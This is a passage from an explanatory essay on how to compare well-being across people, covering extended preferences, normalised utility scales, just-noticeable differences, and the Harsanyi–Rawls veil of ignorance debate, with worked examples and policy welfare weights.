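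Broome replies that a cause of a preference is not the thing preferred. He imagines someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. At age t, this person's preferences follow

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e,

where c is the amount of comfort and e the amount of excitement. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 3.93 at age 60 (using natural logarithms). It doesn't follow that the person would like to be older. Age determines which preferences they have, and the formula contains no information about whether they prefer one age to another. To see this, divide the formula by t/100. At any given age this only changes the unit, so the new formula represents exactly the same preferences. But its value falls from 18.85 to 6.55 between the ages of 20 and 60.

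The unit is therefore arbitrary again. Upbringing has the same role in the comparison between Ann and Bob as age has here. Harsanyi's universal function contains one preference ordering for each possible upbringing, and nothing in it connects one ordering to another.

People also can't escape the causes of their tastes by thinking about them. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's, because he cares about contributing to knowledge. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Each can know that they would feel differently in the other's place and still prefer their own.

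Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If Carol took on all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of Carol would remain. That life would therefore be exactly as good for Carol as it is for Ann, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines living it. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank these lives alike.

Broome accepts everything here except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. One defence of this assumption is that well-being is getting what one prefers. But then Ann's life could be better than Bob's just because Carol prefers it, which is hard to believe. The other defence is that well-being is separate from preference, but that people prefer it when they are rational and well informed. The argument then covers only such people, and Broome sees nothing irrational or ignorant in the adviser's taste for an opulent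 life.

Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, so he takes the failure of these arguments to refute the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences. That seems a fair conclusion about Harsanyi's argument for shared extended preferences, but it leaves open whether extended preferences that differ between people could be of some use.

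*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (Adler 2014) defends a revised version of the programme. In an earlier book, Adler had proposed ranking one life at least as high as another if and only if everyone's extended preferences do so. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) objects that this gives everybody a veto. If a single rational and well-informed person thinks education makes a life worse, a life with more education no longer ranks as better than an otherwise identical life with less. In any medium-sized country, almost no two lives would be comparable.

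Greaves and Lederman prove that many other rules have the same defect. Their "Spinelessness Theorem" is a relative of Arrow's theorem, but it allows the ranking to leave some lives incomparable. It assumes that extended preferences can vary fairly widely, and that the rule for combining them makes "better than" transitive and meets Arrow's conditions of unanimity and independence (the comparison of two lives depends only on how people rank those two). It follows that some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and that each member can block any verdict. If the rule treats people equally, this group must include everyone, so everyone has a veto. As with Arrow's theorem, adding information about the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid the result while the independence condition holds.

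Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the independence condition. One rule that violates it is the Kemeny–Young rule, which chooses the overall ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's rankings, so the result for two lives can depend on how people rank other lives. They don't endorse this rule as it stands, because it ignores strength of preference, but they think a version for utilities deserves study. They also warn that some rules would make extended preferences redundant. If we are willing to score lives by their position in each person's ranking, we can score Ann's and Bob's ordinary preferences the same way, without asking for their preferences about being other people.

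They don't expect the programme to succeed in any case. In their companion paper they argue that it must overrule people's preferences about their own lives, leave most lives incomparable, or make the connection between preferences and well-being holistic and ungrounded. People could be overruled because, if Laurence's extended preferences count, they may help determine whether meat is better than fish for Makena. When people's extended preferences differ, an analyst who relies on them must also decide how much each person's count, which means weighting people before having the comparisons that were supposed to supply the weights.

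### Putting everyone on the same scale

A simpler approach is to put everyone's ordinary utilities on a standard scale, without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. The best-known version, which economists call relative utilitarianism, sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds up the utilities for each option. Ann's and Bob's utilities are already on this scale, so the rule selects b.

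Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave relative utilitarianism an axiomatic basis in 1999. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) reports that they showed it to be the only rule that satisfies certain conditions, which are roughly weakened versions of Arrow's. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) derives the same rule from plainer axioms. These axioms require the planner to satisfy the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimity and ignore who holds which preferences. Harsanyi's theorem then implies a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the remaining axioms restrict what the weights may depend on.

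Arrow's independence condition would forbid the planner to use preferences about options that are not on the menu. Arrow also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that removing an option from the menu leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. No rule meets all of the requirements, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of these two. They call an option "comparable" if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over the other options, which means it is nobody's uniquely best or uniquely worst option. Under the weakened condition, only comparable options have to be irrelevant to how the others are ranked. The weights can then depend on each person's best and worst options, and the axioms lead to a scale on which each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

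Which condition the planner weakens matters a great deal. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce, in which four healthy children get 1,001 toys each under option x and 1,000 each under option y. A fifth child, who is ill, dies under x and recovers under y. If the planner keeps Arrow's independence condition, each child's utilities are scaled from 0 to 1 using only the options on the menu. Each healthy child then has a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the sick child has the reverse, so x wins by 4 to 1. On any menu of two options, this version follows the majority.

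If the planner instead keeps the ranking independent of the menu, the scale covers everything that could conceivably happen, including the death of each healthy child. One more toy is then a tiny part of each child's range. With utilities of 0 for dying, 0.999 for 1,000 toys and 1 for 1,001 toys, x scores 4 and y scores nearly 5. This version is Dhillon and Mertens's rule, and it picks y, as almost anyone would want.

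The analyst still has to decide which outcomes are conceivable, and Greaves and Lederman doubt that "possible" has sharp enough boundaries for this. They also point out that one person may have more at stake than another. Kate may care far more than John about flavours of ice cream, but if flavours are the only options, scaling both people's preferences to the same range treats their stakes as equal. A defender can reply that this objection is much weaker when the scale covers all conceivable options, and Greaves and Lederman agree that intuition is less clear in that case. It may be true that nobody's whole range of possible lives matters more than anybody else's, but this is a moral claim about equality and is not part of Kate's or John's preferences.

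A common scale also doesn't have to depend only on the extremes. We could give everyone the same standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically lie from their average. Over the four options, the standard deviation is 0.426 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation and adding the results gives 2.35 for a and 2.12 for b, so a wins. Bob loses influence because he likes two of the four options, which spreads his utilities more widely than Ann's.

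The result depends on option c. It gives Bob the same as b and Ann slightly less, so no planner who respects unanimity would choose it. Without c, the standard deviations become 0.460 and 0.471, and b wins by 2.23 to 2.17.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued that equal variances are better than the alternatives, though for weighing rival moral theories rather than people. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) uses a scale with equal spread only to measure how similar two people's preferences are. It gives an example in which one person gains 0.71 from a change of candidate and another loses 0.35, and warns against concluding from these numbers that the gain is larger.

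Equal ranges are sensitive to useless options too. Adding an option e that gives Ann 0 and Bob −1 doubles Bob's range, even though e is worse than d for Bob and no better for Ann. Each of Bob's other gains then counts for half as much, and a now beats b by 1.5 to 1.05. Arrow called the method "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity. Dhillon and Mertens respond by starting with a set of options so wide that it already includes everyone's best and worst.

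In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) instead measure each person's range only over undominated options, meaning those where no alternative would make one person better off without making another worse off. In the example, these are a, b and gambles between the two. Ann's utility runs from 0.05 to 1 and Bob's from 0 to 1. After rescaling, a gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, while b does the opposite, so a and b tie. Options c, d and e no longer affect the result.

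| What everyone has in common | Bob's unit in Ann's units | Total for a | Total for b | Higher ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range over a, b, c, d | 1.00 | 1 | 1.05 | b |
| Standard deviation over a, b, c, d | 0.85 | 2.35 | 2.12 | a |
| Standard deviation over a, b, d | 0.98 | 2.17 | 2.23 | b |
| Range over a, b, c, d, e | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.05 | a |
| Range over undominated options | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | tie |

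Ann's and Bob's preferences about a, b and d are the same in every row.

Gonczarowski and Segev prove that six axioms single out their scale, using only people's preferences over the given options. Most of the axioms are familiar, such as respect for unanimity and equal treatment. The distinctive one is a version of independence, under which removing options must not change the differences in social value between those that remain, provided that each person's best option and worst undominated option stay as good as before. They acknowledge that changing an axiom might lead to a very different result. In their example, the independence axiom refers to each person's worst option overall instead of the worst undominated one, and a similar analysis leads to relative utilitarianism. For Ann and Bob, this change turns a tie into a win for b.

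When two people disagree about the only two undominated options, this scale always produces a tie, even if one of them would lose their life and the other an afternoon. Gonczarowski and Segev could fairly reply that preferences over the two options don't reveal the difference in stakes. They developed the measure for problems like assigning objects without money, where comparisons between people are especially hard to justify. But a planner who knows that a life is at stake would have to ignore that knowledge to follow the method.

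One way to try to avoid weights is to multiply utilities instead of adding them, as the Nash social welfare function does. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, every product rises tenfold and the ranking stays the same. But the function needs a fixed zero. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who axiomatized it in 1979, used a state that is among the worst for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. The function also violates Harsanyi's premises, since it isn't a weighted sum.

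In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call utilities comparable if they share a unit, as they do when t extra units of some good always add t to everyone's utility. The good may exist only in the mathematics. They prove that a planner who relies on such utilities, and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, must add them up. Their definition excludes most ways of assigning numbers to preferences, which gives economists a test for when addition makes sense. But people's preferences may allow more than one common unit. Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash function are all sums of comparable utilities in different units, and Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires "additional economic or normative considerations".

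### Counting noticeable differences

All the normalised scales depend on which options we list. We could avoid this by using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit of utility, since a person's ability to notice differences doesn't depend on the list. For example, someone who adds sugar to coffee a few grains at a time will eventually notice a difference, and the smallest noticeable step would count as one unit. Francis Edgeworth proposed this in the nineteenth century, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng took it up in the 1970s, and Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have done so more recently.

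A model that Duncan Luce introduced in 1956 shows how such a step could fix the scale. In the form given by *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024), a person prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the just-noticeable difference. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, we must also multiply her δ by ten to describe the same preferences, so the number of steps between two options doesn't change. Suppose δ is 0.02 for Ann and 0.05 for Bob. Measured from d, option a is worth 50 steps to Ann, while b is worth 2.5 steps to her and 20 to Bob. Option a wins by 50 to 22.5. If we swap the two thresholds, b wins by 51 to 20.

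This has an advantage over the other methods, because δ is a fact about each person that an experimenter could in principle measure. But the experiment doesn't show how much a step matters to that person. Someone who can distinguish fifty grades of tea would get more weight in decisions about tea than someone who can distinguish five, even if the second person cares more about tea. To add up the steps, the analyst has to assume that a step is worth the same to everybody.

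A defender of using the smallest noticeable change as the unit can answer that a change nobody notices makes nobody better off. The smallest noticeable change would then be the smallest possible gain in well-being, and it would be natural to count all such gains equally. This is a reason for choosing the unit, but it relies on claims about well-being and fairness that people could reject without being inconsistent in their own choices.

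The first part of the answer is also disputed. Suppose a drinker can't tell the first of three cups from the second, or the second from the third, but can tell the first from the third. In Luce's model, the drinker is indifferent between the cups in each of the first two pairs. Greaves and Lederman both deny that imperceptible differences could justify such preferences. One thinks that no such pattern exists in any sense of "perceptible" that matters to well-being, and the other thinks that the pattern wouldn't justify the indifference even if it existed.

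The model also uses the same δ along the whole scale. If Ann notices small changes more easily when she is badly off, counting steps and looking at her choices between gambles will give different measures of her gains, and the analyst must decide which to use.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) considers a planner who follows a unanimous preference when each person's gain reaches that person's threshold. This planner's utility function is close to a weighted sum, but the bound on how close depends on comparing thresholds between people.

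### Rough comparisons

Many decisions don't require exact weights. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, contrasts Zara, whose family and friends are healthy, comfortable and safe, with Juan, whose family and friends are suffering in a concentration camp. Hardly anyone would doubt that Zara is better off, even if we couldn't rank two people in similar circumstances. Pivato's theory follows each person's ranking of their own circumstances and leaves many comparisons between people undecided. In its utilitarian version, one policy is better than another if it gives higher average utility on every scale that fits the comparisons we can make.

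Suppose we know only that a unit of Bob's utility is worth between half and twice a unit of Ann's. A policy that gives Ann 10 units and takes 3 from Bob is an improvement, because his loss is worth at most 6 of her units. The choice between a and b remains open, because 0.95 lies inside the range. Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for questions like whether to transfer wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

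This approach is more modest and more believable than the others. But the range comes from what an observer knows about health, safety and suffering, not from Zara's or Juan's preferences. Observers may also disagree about where the range ends. An analyst chooses a by narrowing Ann and Bob's range to between 0.8 and 0.9, or b by narrowing it to between 1 and 1.1.

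## Would everyone choose the same rule without knowing their place in society?

Ann and Bob may disagree about weights because they know who they are. Ann gains from weights that favour her, and even if she tries to be fair, her own tastes influence how she judges Bob's life. Harsanyi and Rawls both used a veil of ignorance to remove this source of disagreement. If everyone behind the veil would choose the same rule, there would be some reason to say that the rule comes from the people themselves.

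### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist William Vickrey published the idea first, in a 1945 paper that was mostly about something else. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, recalls having read that paper and missed its implications for social choice. Vickrey imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of landing in the shoes of any member. Harsanyi had the same idea independently in 1953, in a two-page note, and developed it in 1955 and 1977. In its mature form, the argument has four steps:

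1. A moral judgement is a preference that takes no account of one's own position. To form one, an observer imagines not knowing who they will be.
2. The observer assumes an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of the n members of society.
3. Being person i means having that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The observer must therefore rank options for person i exactly as person i does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.
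4. The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

The observer then values each policy x at

W(x) = (1/n)V(x,1) + (1/n)V(x,2) + … + (1/n)V(x,n),

where V(x,1) is the utility that the observer assigns to being person 1 under policy x. This is average utility. In a population of fixed size, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total, so the rule is utilitarian addition with equal weights. In the three-person example, where Policy A gives utilities of 10, 6 and 1 and Policy B gives 6, 5 and 4, the observer chooses A.

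This argument has two advantages over the social aggregation theorem. It doesn't assume that society has consistent preferences of its own, since the observer is a single person. It also gives everyone's preferences equal weight, because the observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society, whereas the theorem left the weights open.

Vickrey's chooser doesn't know their future income but keeps their own tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, objects that such a person isn't detached enough from their own perspective to make a moral judgement. Harsanyi had already dealt with this in a 1955 footnote, where he requires the observer to judge each position using the attitudes of the person who occupies it.

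The principle of acceptance doesn't settle all the comparisons the observer needs to make. In an example from Sen, one person is a devout Hindu and another a devout Muslim, and everyone eats either beef or pork. The observer must agree that beef is worse than pork for the Hindu, and that pork is worse than beef for the Muslim. But the principle doesn't determine whether it is worse to be the Hindu eating beef or the Muslim eating pork, and the average depends on comparisons of this kind.

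### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would agree on for the basic institutions of their society. They agree in what he called the original position, behind a veil of ignorance that hides more than Harsanyi's. The parties don't know their class, their talents, their idea of a good life, their attitude to risk or the generation they belong to, but they know general facts about economics and psychology. Rawls describes an agreement among several parties, but Fleurbaey and colleagues note that they all have the same information and aims, so we can just as well imagine one person choosing.

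Rawls also refused to give this person any probabilities. The parties don't know whether a fair lottery will assign their places, or how many places are good or bad. If they assumed a one-in-three chance of being the third person, they would be making that number up, and Rawls thought it too weak a basis for a choice that will shape their whole lives and their descendants' lives.

Without probabilities, the parties can't calculate an expected utility. Rawls didn't think people should always respond to such uncertainty by looking only at the worst outcome. He thought it reasonable under three conditions:

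- The chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thinks the original position comes close to meeting all three conditions for using the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. The veil of ignorance leaves people no basis for estimating the probability of ending up in any given social position. His principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, while a society that maximized average utility might permit serfdom or deny some people their basic liberties.

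The parties would therefore choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the benefit of the least advantaged. Maximin governs only the requirement to benefit the least advantaged, which Rawls called the difference principle.

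The difference principle also identifies the least advantaged by their expected lifetime share of primary goods, not by their utility. Primary goods are things people need whatever their plans: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. Economists who describe Rawls's view as maximin over utility simplify it, as Manski acknowledges. If the figures in the three-person example are utilities, Rawls's theory can't rank the policies. If they are shares of primary goods, and liberties and opportunities are equal under both policies, the theory selects B, because the smallest share is 4 rather than 1.

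Rawls avoided utilities because he thought that society owes people a fair share of resources and should leave them to decide what to do with it. Arrow illustrates the consequence with one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without rare clarets and plovers' eggs. If their incomes are equal, Rawls counts them as equally well off.

That seems right for claret, but Arrow gives another example, a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year (in 1973) to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If only income counts, this person has no claim to extra help. If health is also a primary good, someone has to decide how much income makes up for how much illness, which Arrow thinks is as hard in principle as comparing utilities. He adds that if a single primary good were enough for comparing people, utilitarians could use it too. So comparing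 people by primary goods still requires weights, though on goods rather than on people.

### How attitudes to risk change the choice

Harsanyi and Rawls seem to disagree about the three-person example, but much of the disagreement depends on what the figures measure. Suppose they are annual incomes in tens of thousands of dollars, and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their income. Harsanyi's observer then calculates

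A: (3.16 + 2.45 + 1)/3 = 2.20
B: (2.45 + 2.24 + 2)/3 = 2.23

and chooses B, even though average income is higher under A. The observer is still adding up utilities with equal weights. The rule now favours equality because people are cautious about their incomes, so an extra dollar adds more utility when they are poor.

Rawls objected that average utilitarianism assumes people are neutral about risk. Arrow replies that this is a mistake, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function already reflects a person's caution. He also shows that maximin is a limiting case of Harsanyi's rule. Suppose the utility of an income y is −1/yᵃ, where a is positive and a higher a means a more cautious person. For each attitude to risk, the table shows the certain income that an observer would consider as good as an equal chance of each of the three incomes.

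| Utility of income y | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| y (neutral about risk) | 5.67 | 5.00 | A |
| √y | 4.86 | 4.97 | B |
| −1/y (a = 1) | 2.37 | 4.86 | B |
| −1/y¹⁰ (a = 10) | 1.12 | 4.41 | B |
| limit as a grows | 1 | 4 | B |

In the limit, the observer cares only about the lowest income. This is a weak argument for maximin, because hardly anyone is that cautious. Someone with a = 10 would rather have $11,200 for certain than take the gamble in Policy A, which offers equal chances of $10,000, $60,000 and $100,000. But we can't tell how much redistribution Harsanyi's utilitarian rule would recommend until we know how people feel about risk.

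People also differ in their attitudes to risk. In Vickrey's version, a risk-neutral chooser picks A, while one with square-root utility picks B. Mongin points out that Vickrey gets a single rule only by assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, apply a distinction like Sen's, between utility and well-being, to the observer. If well-being has its own fully comparable scale, an observer who accepts each person's attitude to risk ranks policies by a sum of the form

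g(b₁) + g(b₂) + … + g(bₙ),

where b₁ is the well-being of person 1. (This version assumes that everyone shares the same attitude to risk and that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being.) The curve g reflects people's caution about their well-being. If g is a straight line, the observer is a utilitarian, but g may also be curved enough to bring the ranking close to maximin.

A utilitarian could try to rule out curves by restricting the information available to the observer, so that the ranking must stay the same when everyone's well-being is raised by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Square roots fail this test, since adding 10 to every figure in the three-person example reversed the ranking. Every other curve fails too, which leaves only a straight line. But Blackorby and colleagues find no persuasive reason for the restriction. The veil is supposed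 to hide morally irrelevant facts, such as the observer's name, and how well off people are is morally relevant.

They also doubt whether g should come from people's attitudes to risk, and suggest that it may require a separate moral decision. There is a good case for this, because someone who gambles with their own income accepts a possible loss for a possible gain. But if a planner adopts Policy A, the third person gets the loss and the other two get the gains. The third person might happily take such a gamble alone and still object to a society organized this way. This again raises the choice between equal prospects and more equal results. Manski notes that equal chances put no limit on inequality afterwards, while maximin ignores the distribution above the minimum.

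The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Buchak keeps the equal chances but replaces expected utility theory with a theory that allows people to give extra weight to worse outcomes. The chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chooser gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. With the original figures as utilities, the values are

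A: 1 + (2/3)² × 5 + (1/3)² × 4 = 3.67
B: 4 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 4.56

and the chooser prefers B. This amounts to a weighted sum in which the worst-off person has a weight of 5/9, the middle person 3/9 and the best-off person 1/9. The weights depend on people's ranks, so a person's weight falls if they overtake someone else. With r(p) = pᵏ, the choice switches from A to B when k is about 1.35.

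Buchak thinks a range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, and that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should use the most cautious attitude in that range. This leads to a rule that favours the worse off without giving them absolute priority. One objection is that the rule violates the independence axiom, but Buchak's theory of rational choice rejects that axiom, partly because so many sensible people violate it. The greater difficulty for anyone hoping to derive the rule from preferences is that somebody has to decide which attitudes are reasonable and how to choose for people who differ.

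A chooser can also refuse to assign probabilities without adopting maximin. Arrow mentions his work with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which gave axioms under which such a chooser considers only the best and worst outcomes. The simplest such rule ranks options by a weighted average of the two. The table compares several choosers, again using the original figures as utilities.

| Chooser behind the veil | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
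|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal chances | 5.67 | 5.00 | A |
| Expected utility, chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 | 4.50 | 4.75 | B |
| Equal weight on best and worst | 5.50 | 5.00 | A |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | 3.67 | 4.56 | B |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | B |

None of these choosers knows who they will be, and none is choosing in their own favour, but they still disagree.

### The exchange over maximin

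Harsanyi attacked Rawls's theory in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), partly with examples of individual choices. In one, someone has a tedious, badly paid job in New York and gets an offer for an excellent one in Chicago. To take it, they must fly, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. A person following maximin would stay in New York, because dying is the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. Harsanyi pointed out that nobody could live by such a rule.

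Harsanyi's other examples concern choices between people. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotics to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. He thought that maximin would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, and that most people would disagree.

Rawls had already given part of an answer in a 1974 paper, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, where he wrote that maximin applies to the basic structure of society and not to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. The New Yorker's decision also doesn't meet Rawls's three conditions for cautious choice, since the New Yorker knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job.

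This reply deals with Harsanyi's cases, but similar ones arise for institutions. Arrow imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. A health system is part of a society's basic structure, and maximin seems to require it to pay for these procedures. Rawls answered that such conflicts won't occur in practice, because in a well-ordered society the fortunes of different groups rise together. Arrow thinks this looks clearly false. A government that cuts both the top rate of income tax and welfare payments helps the rich and hurts the poor. And if all groups did rise and fall together, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so there would be little reason to argue about which rule to use.

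Rawls's more important arguments concern life after the veil lifts. The parties are making a lasting agreement, so they shouldn't accept terms they may be unable to honour. Rawls called this problem the strains of commitment. Under Policy A, the third person must accept a low position for life because the other two gain more than the third person loses. Rawls thought this required too much sympathy with others. Under the difference principle, those who have less can see that the inequalities work to their advantage, so they have a reason to support the arrangement. Rawls expected a society with such principles to be more stable, because people who grew up in it would come to accept them.

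These arguments are better than the argument from the worst outcome because they don't depend on extreme caution. But better-off people feel strains too. In the move from A to B, the first person loses 4 units, which is more than the third person gains. In his last contribution to the debate, which Fleurbaey and colleagues published in 2008, Harsanyi warned that absolute priority for the worst-off group could lead to redistribution so extreme that it might set off a civil war. The editors comment that economists have often used maximin to calculate income taxes without getting extreme results. Arrow's explanation is that if tax rates are too high, productive people work less, which leaves less money to transfer to the poor. Maximin therefore stops short of full equality, because going further would leave the poor worse off.

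Rawls could reply that the first person's sacrifice is easier to bear, since that person still has the most under B. This psychological claim is plausible, but a utilitarian can accept it. If Policy A would cause resentment and unrest, these effects lower people's utilities, so the figures of 10, 6 and 1 should already include them, and Harsanyi's observer would take them into account. The argument from strains is an objection to adding utilities only if some burdens are too much to ask of people even when the totals include every effect of those burdens.

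A compromise would be to guarantee equal liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum, and to maximize average utility above that minimum. This removes the intolerable outcomes, so one of Rawls's three conditions for cautious choice no longer holds. Rawls considered such a rule in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) but still preferred the difference principle because of reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more should do so on terms that those who gain less can accept. This argument may convince people who share that ideal, but it is now a moral argument, because Rawls no longer claims that self-interest would require choosing maximin.

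### Would everyone behind the veil agree?

Harsanyi's argument leads to a single rule only if every observer assigns the same utilities to being each person. Mongin shows that this assumption does not follow from equal chances, acceptance and expected utility. Without it, each observer still averages utilities but uses their own numbers. Suppose one observer takes the figures in the three-person example as they stand, while another thinks the third person's units are worth twice as much as the others'. The second observer's averages are 6 for A and 6.33 for B. Both observers respect everyone's preferences and assume equal chances, but they choose different policies.

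Harsanyi defended the assumption with the argument about the causes of preferences that Broome rejects. Mongin raises a different objection, that observers who know all these causes, and so agree on how satisfied each person would be, may still have different preferences. In Mongin's adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker. They may have these preferences even if each understands perfectly how satisfied the other is.

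One could drop preferences and have the observers average the amounts of well-being they agree on. Mongin considers this the more promising way to make the observers' comparisons uniform, but the result would no longer be a theorem about preferences. Expected utility theory is about how to represent preferences between gambles, so we would need a separate ethical argument to justify averaging quantities of well-being measured in some other way.

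Mongin also questions the equal chances. Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance, and then from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second step relies on an old and much disputed principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think otherwise. A consistent chooser in Savage's sense assigns a probability to each position, but the probabilities needn't be equal. Someone who gives being the third person a probability above 5/11, and splits the rest equally between the other two positions, chooses B.

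That everyone matters equally is a good moral reason to make the chances equal, but it makes the equal weights an assumption of the argument, not a result. Mongin concludes that Harsanyi's argument can't fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality. In 1968 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik suggested using Harsanyi's other theorem to combine the observers' differing moral preferences. Mongin doubts that unanimity has the same authority over moral views as over personal interests, and notes that the theorem fails when the observers' probabilities differ.

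Rawls's thicker veil removes some of these disagreements, because the parties don't know their own tastes or attitudes to risk. Arrow argues that others remain, because the parties are supposed to know the general facts about the world and people disagree about what those are. Rawls defends religious toleration by arguing that nobody behind the veil knows which religion they will have. A Catholic might answer that the truth of Catholicism is one of the general facts any sensible person would know behind the veil, and that everyone's salvation depends on it. Arrow strongly favours toleration but doesn't think that appealing to the original position can refute this answer.

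The parties might also care about one another. Rawls assumes that they pursue only their own interests, but the veil hides only who they are, so they could still be benevolent or envious. If some are more benevolent than others, they may choose different rules. Arrow's deeper worry is that people with different experiences can never have quite the same information, so there may be no principle that all of them could accept. He ended his review with the claim that "there cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all". Manski quotes this line when considering the same question, and he finds it hard to regard the arguments of Harsanyi and Rawls as more than ingenious thought experiments, because neither of them established that all rational people would agree.

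### Agreement as a model of fairness

Contractualists, who hold that principles are justified if people could agree to them under fair conditions, reply that Rawls wasn't predicting what a population would say. He described the original position as a way to combine restrictions we already accept on arguments about justice. For example, most of us think that being rich is not a good reason to favour low taxes on the rich, so the veil hides from the parties whether they are rich. Each of the original position's other features should have a similar justification, and the agreement then shows which principles these restrictions support together.

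On this view, it doesn't matter that no one has ever stood behind the veil. Choices in laboratory experiments that hide people's future payoffs also matter less, because the participants' own tastes and beliefs still influence them. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind. The third person can't be bound by a promise they never made. If they should accept the result, it must be because there are good reasons for the set-up.

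Rawls also thought the original position needed justification. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe his test, which he called reflective equilibrium. We compare the principles that come out of the original position with our considered judgements about justice, and revise either until they fit. Rawls was willing to adjust the description of the original position in the process.

This is a convincing answer to the complaint that nobody has checked whether people would agree, but it makes the rule depend on the theorist's judgement about what the veil should hide. Harsanyi hides people's identities, gives the observer an equal chance of being each person, and respects people's actual attitudes to risk. Rawls hides those attitudes as well and allows no probabilities. We can't determine from the three people's preferences which veil is fair. An official who defends Policy B by saying that everyone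 would choose it behind a veil still has to defend that veil, and a supporter of Policy A can reply by describing a different one.

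## How do analysts choose the rule in practice?

Economists who advise on taxes, medicines, regulations or climate change write down a formula, usually a sum of dollars, healthy years or utilities, and calculate which policy scores highest. They seldom appeal to a veil of ignorance. Someone still has to decide what to add up and how much weight to give each person's share.

### Two reasons to weight a dollar

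Suppose a regulation would be worth $100 to every household with an income of $37,500 and would cost $200 to every household with an income of $75,000, which is close to the US median. If there are equally many of each, the regulation loses $100 for every pair of households. An analyst who thinks that money matters more to poorer households can multiply each gain and loss by a welfare weight,

w = (y/m)^(−ε),

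where y is the household's income, m is the median income and ε is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. With ε = 1.4, a 1% rise in income lowers the utility of one more dollar by about 1.4%. At half the median, w = 0.5^(−1.4) = 2.64, so a dollar there counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar at the median.

| ε | Weight at half the median | Net result per pair of households |
|---|---|---|
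| 0 | 1.00 | −$100 |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | −$48 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | $0 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | +$64 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | +$200 |

The regulation passes if ε is above 1.

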